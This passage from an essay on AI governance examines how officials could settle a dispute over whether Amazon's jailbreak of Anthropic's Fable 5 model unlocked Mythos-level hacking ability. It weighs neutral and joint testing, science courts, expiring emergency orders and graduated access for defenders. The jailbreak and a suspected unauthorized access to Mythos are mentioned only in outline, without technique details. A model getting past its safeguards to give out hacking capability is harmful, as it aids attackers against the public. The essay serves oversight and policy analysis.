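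AI developers already fix some rules in advance. METR notes that their policies set conditions for halting development or deployment if safeguards are insufficient. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires a risk to be "net new" before the company gives it priority, which implies a baseline. According to OpenAI's *ai policy window*, the company also added a compulsory test of Astra's alignment (whether the model behaves as people intend) before wider internal use. But a company can rewrite its own rules, as Anthropic did with its weapons threshold two weeks before it released Mythos 5. Someone outside the company should have to approve any change made after testing begins.

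OpenAI has since proposed that companies prove their safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to pass an agreed capability limit. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the limits would rest partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's own scores, and the proposal leaves enforcement unresolved.

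Perplexity would have been useless in the Fable 5 dispute because a jailbreak changes what users can get from a model without changing how well the underlying model predicts text. A rule for such disputes has to require measuring what people can do with the jailbroken model.

Who writes the rules also matters. OpenAI wants international standards to provide "shared definitions of high-quality evidence", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*. Thezvi reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027. These companies know the subject well, but the rules would govern their own products. The industry's severity scales for jailbreaks have the same problem.

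No rule covers every case, so officials need to be able to depart from a rule, but they should have to explain in writing why it didn't fit.

### A neutral tester

Someone other than Amazon, Anthropic or the Commerce Department could have repeated Amazon's test in June. The tester would have needed Amazon's report, the version of Fable 5 that the public used, and Mythos 5 for comparison. CAISI had the skill but was part of the Commerce Department. A test by UK AISI would have been more convincing to outsiders, if the order allowed it access.

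The disputing sides can also design a test together. In the 1980s the psychologists Gary Latham and Miriam Erez had conflicting results on whether people work harder towards goals they have helped to set. They ran joint experiments with Edwin Locke, a colleague both trusted, as mediator. Much of the disagreement came from a difference in their instructions whose importance neither had fully appreciated. Latham explained the reasons for an assigned goal, while Erez curtly told people what to do.

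A joint test of Fable 5 could have worked similarly. Amazon would have supplied the technique, officials would have chosen difficult targets, and Anthropic would have checked that the model was running as it did for customers. All three would have approved the design before seeing results, making it much harder to dismiss them by saying the test had measured the wrong thing.

Private testers are in a weaker position because they depend on the companies they assess. They sign contracts with those companies. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), California assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan calls this a possible conflict of interest. Testers also need data and computing power that the companies largely control, according to Hatheway's *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (2026). Governor Newsom signed California's two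 auditor bills in September 2026, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, but audits there remain voluntary. A regulator could reduce this dependence by choosing the tester itself and charging the developer a standard fee.

Repeating a poor test doesn't improve it. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of control over AI, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make sure results show much beyond the settings tested. A second tester who reused Amazon's simple flaws would have confirmed the company's finding but left the main question open.

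In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify*, a study of how governments should check what developers tell them. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) support California's approach, in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and public bodies verify the claims. They regard the state's current law as a first step, and recommend that California strengthen the organisations that evaluate models and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

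Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who contributed to the study, has since joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who was on its advisory group, has joined OpenAI. According to the study, both finished their work on it before they moved. The study's approach is sensible because the companies have most of the expertise. But it is better suited to checking a developer's own report than to resolving a dispute like the one in June, when another company brought the evidence and the government acted within a day.

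California may go further. On 18 November, Newsom released recommendations for mandatory independent testing during training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

### Why nobody built a science court

In 1967 the American physicist and engineer Arthur Kantrowitz proposed what became known as a science court. Scientists on each side of a public dispute would present their evidence and cross-examine each other before a panel of scientific judges. The judges would rule on the facts and leave policy to elected officials. *Proposed Science Court*, an article that defends the idea, describes the outcome as a statement of what is known and unknown, valid only until new evidence appears.

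A presidential advisory group supported an experiment with a science court in the 1970s. In *Elitism vs. Checks and Balances in Communicating Scientific Information to the Public*, Kantrowitz (1993) looked back on his efforts to get a major public test, which never took place. *The Science Court Is Dead*, an introduction to a collection of papers on the idea, concludes that society had largely rejected it.

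Critics doubted that judges could separate facts from values and feared that a panel's findings would carry too much authority. Kantrowitz also needed a dispute in which both sides wanted a hearing. He nearly found one in Minnesota in 1977, when Governor Rudy Perpich proposed a science court on the health and safety of a high-voltage power line. But the farmers who opposed the line also wanted to debate whether it was needed, and the two sides never agreed on terms.

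The same difficulties would arise with AI. A panel could decide whether Amazon's technique unlocked Mythos's hacking ability, but not whether the danger justified taking a tool from hospitals. The Commerce Department could already restrict the model and had little reason to volunteer for cross-examination, so a law would have to require both sides to take part.

Testers can try a jailbreak in days, while the health effects of living near a power line might take decades to appear. A joint test would therefore usually be more useful than a hearing in an AI dispute. A panel could still help when the parties accept the test results but disagree about what they mean.

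### Orders that expire

An official who fears an attack within days can't wait for a panel or even a joint test. American federal courts have a useful model for this. A judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, but must explain why the order can't wait. It expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it for good reason or the other side agrees to an extension.

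Under the same limit, the order of 12 June would have expired on 26 June, only four days before Lutnick lifted it. The larger benefit would have been a written explanation that Anthropic could answer.

Making orders expire isn't enough, because officials can already avoid a court ruling by keeping an order short. The law should require officials to give written reasons within a few days, even if the order has ended, and forbid them from issuing a new order on the same evidence. Trade and EU law impose similar duties to review provisional measures.

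Some of the reasons may be classified. British courts handle this with special advocates, security-cleared lawyers who see the secret evidence and challenge it on behalf of the party excluded from the hearing. Once they have seen the evidence, they normally can't discuss it with that party. In 2011 dozens of special advocates told the government that these closed hearings were inherently unfair.

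The procedure might work better for a jailbreak than for the deportation cases in which Britain first used it. A suspect may be the only person who can explain why he was at a certain address, but a cleared engineer can test a jailbreak without asking the developer anything. The suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos would have been harder to handle this way. An advocate would probably have needed Anthropic's access records, and asking for them might have revealed the secret.

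A short deadline also favours release if testers need more time. That is acceptable when the government can issue another order based on new evidence, but not when the developer is about to publish a model's parameters. In that case, officials should be able to extend the order until testers finish a test scheduled for a fixed date.

Pressure for emergency powers is growing in the states. The recommendations Newsom released would let California order the immediate shutdown of a model. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has instead asked a court to halt the development of ChatGPT until a third party approves its guardrails, according to thezvi. This gives OpenAI a hearing before a judge, which Anthropic did not get in June, but the judge would have to decide which guardrails are adequate, probably with little technical help.

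### Access for defenders during the dispute

Graduated access gives a capability to vetted defenders first and to other people later, if at all. It reduces what defenders lose while testers find out who is right about a model, but it doesn't settle the dispute itself.

Anthropic's Project Glasswing shows that the approach can get flaws fixed. The company reported that Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and the maintainers fixed it. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which began in February 2026, is open to companies and to individuals who verify their identity. Verifying identity makes misuse easier to trace, though it doesn't reveal what someone intends. Neither programme shows how many of the flaws defenders would have found without it.

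Both programmes largely let the companies choose the defenders. Hatheway objects that Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos left the public relying on the discretion of a few executives. Government selection was no more open in June, when Lutnick's list seems to have excluded many firms that had been using Mythos. A fairer scheme would publish its criteria, such as how many people depend on the applicant's software, and let rejected applicants appeal.

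Outsiders can also gain access, as they did to Mythos in April, and each additional partner gives thieves another target. If officials suspected a leak in June, that was a reason to suspend the partner involved or require better security, but a weaker reason to cut off every partner.

In his first letter, Lutnick could have exempted the existing Mythos 5 partners, who gained nothing from Amazon's technique, while restricting Fable 5 until someone tested the jailbreak.
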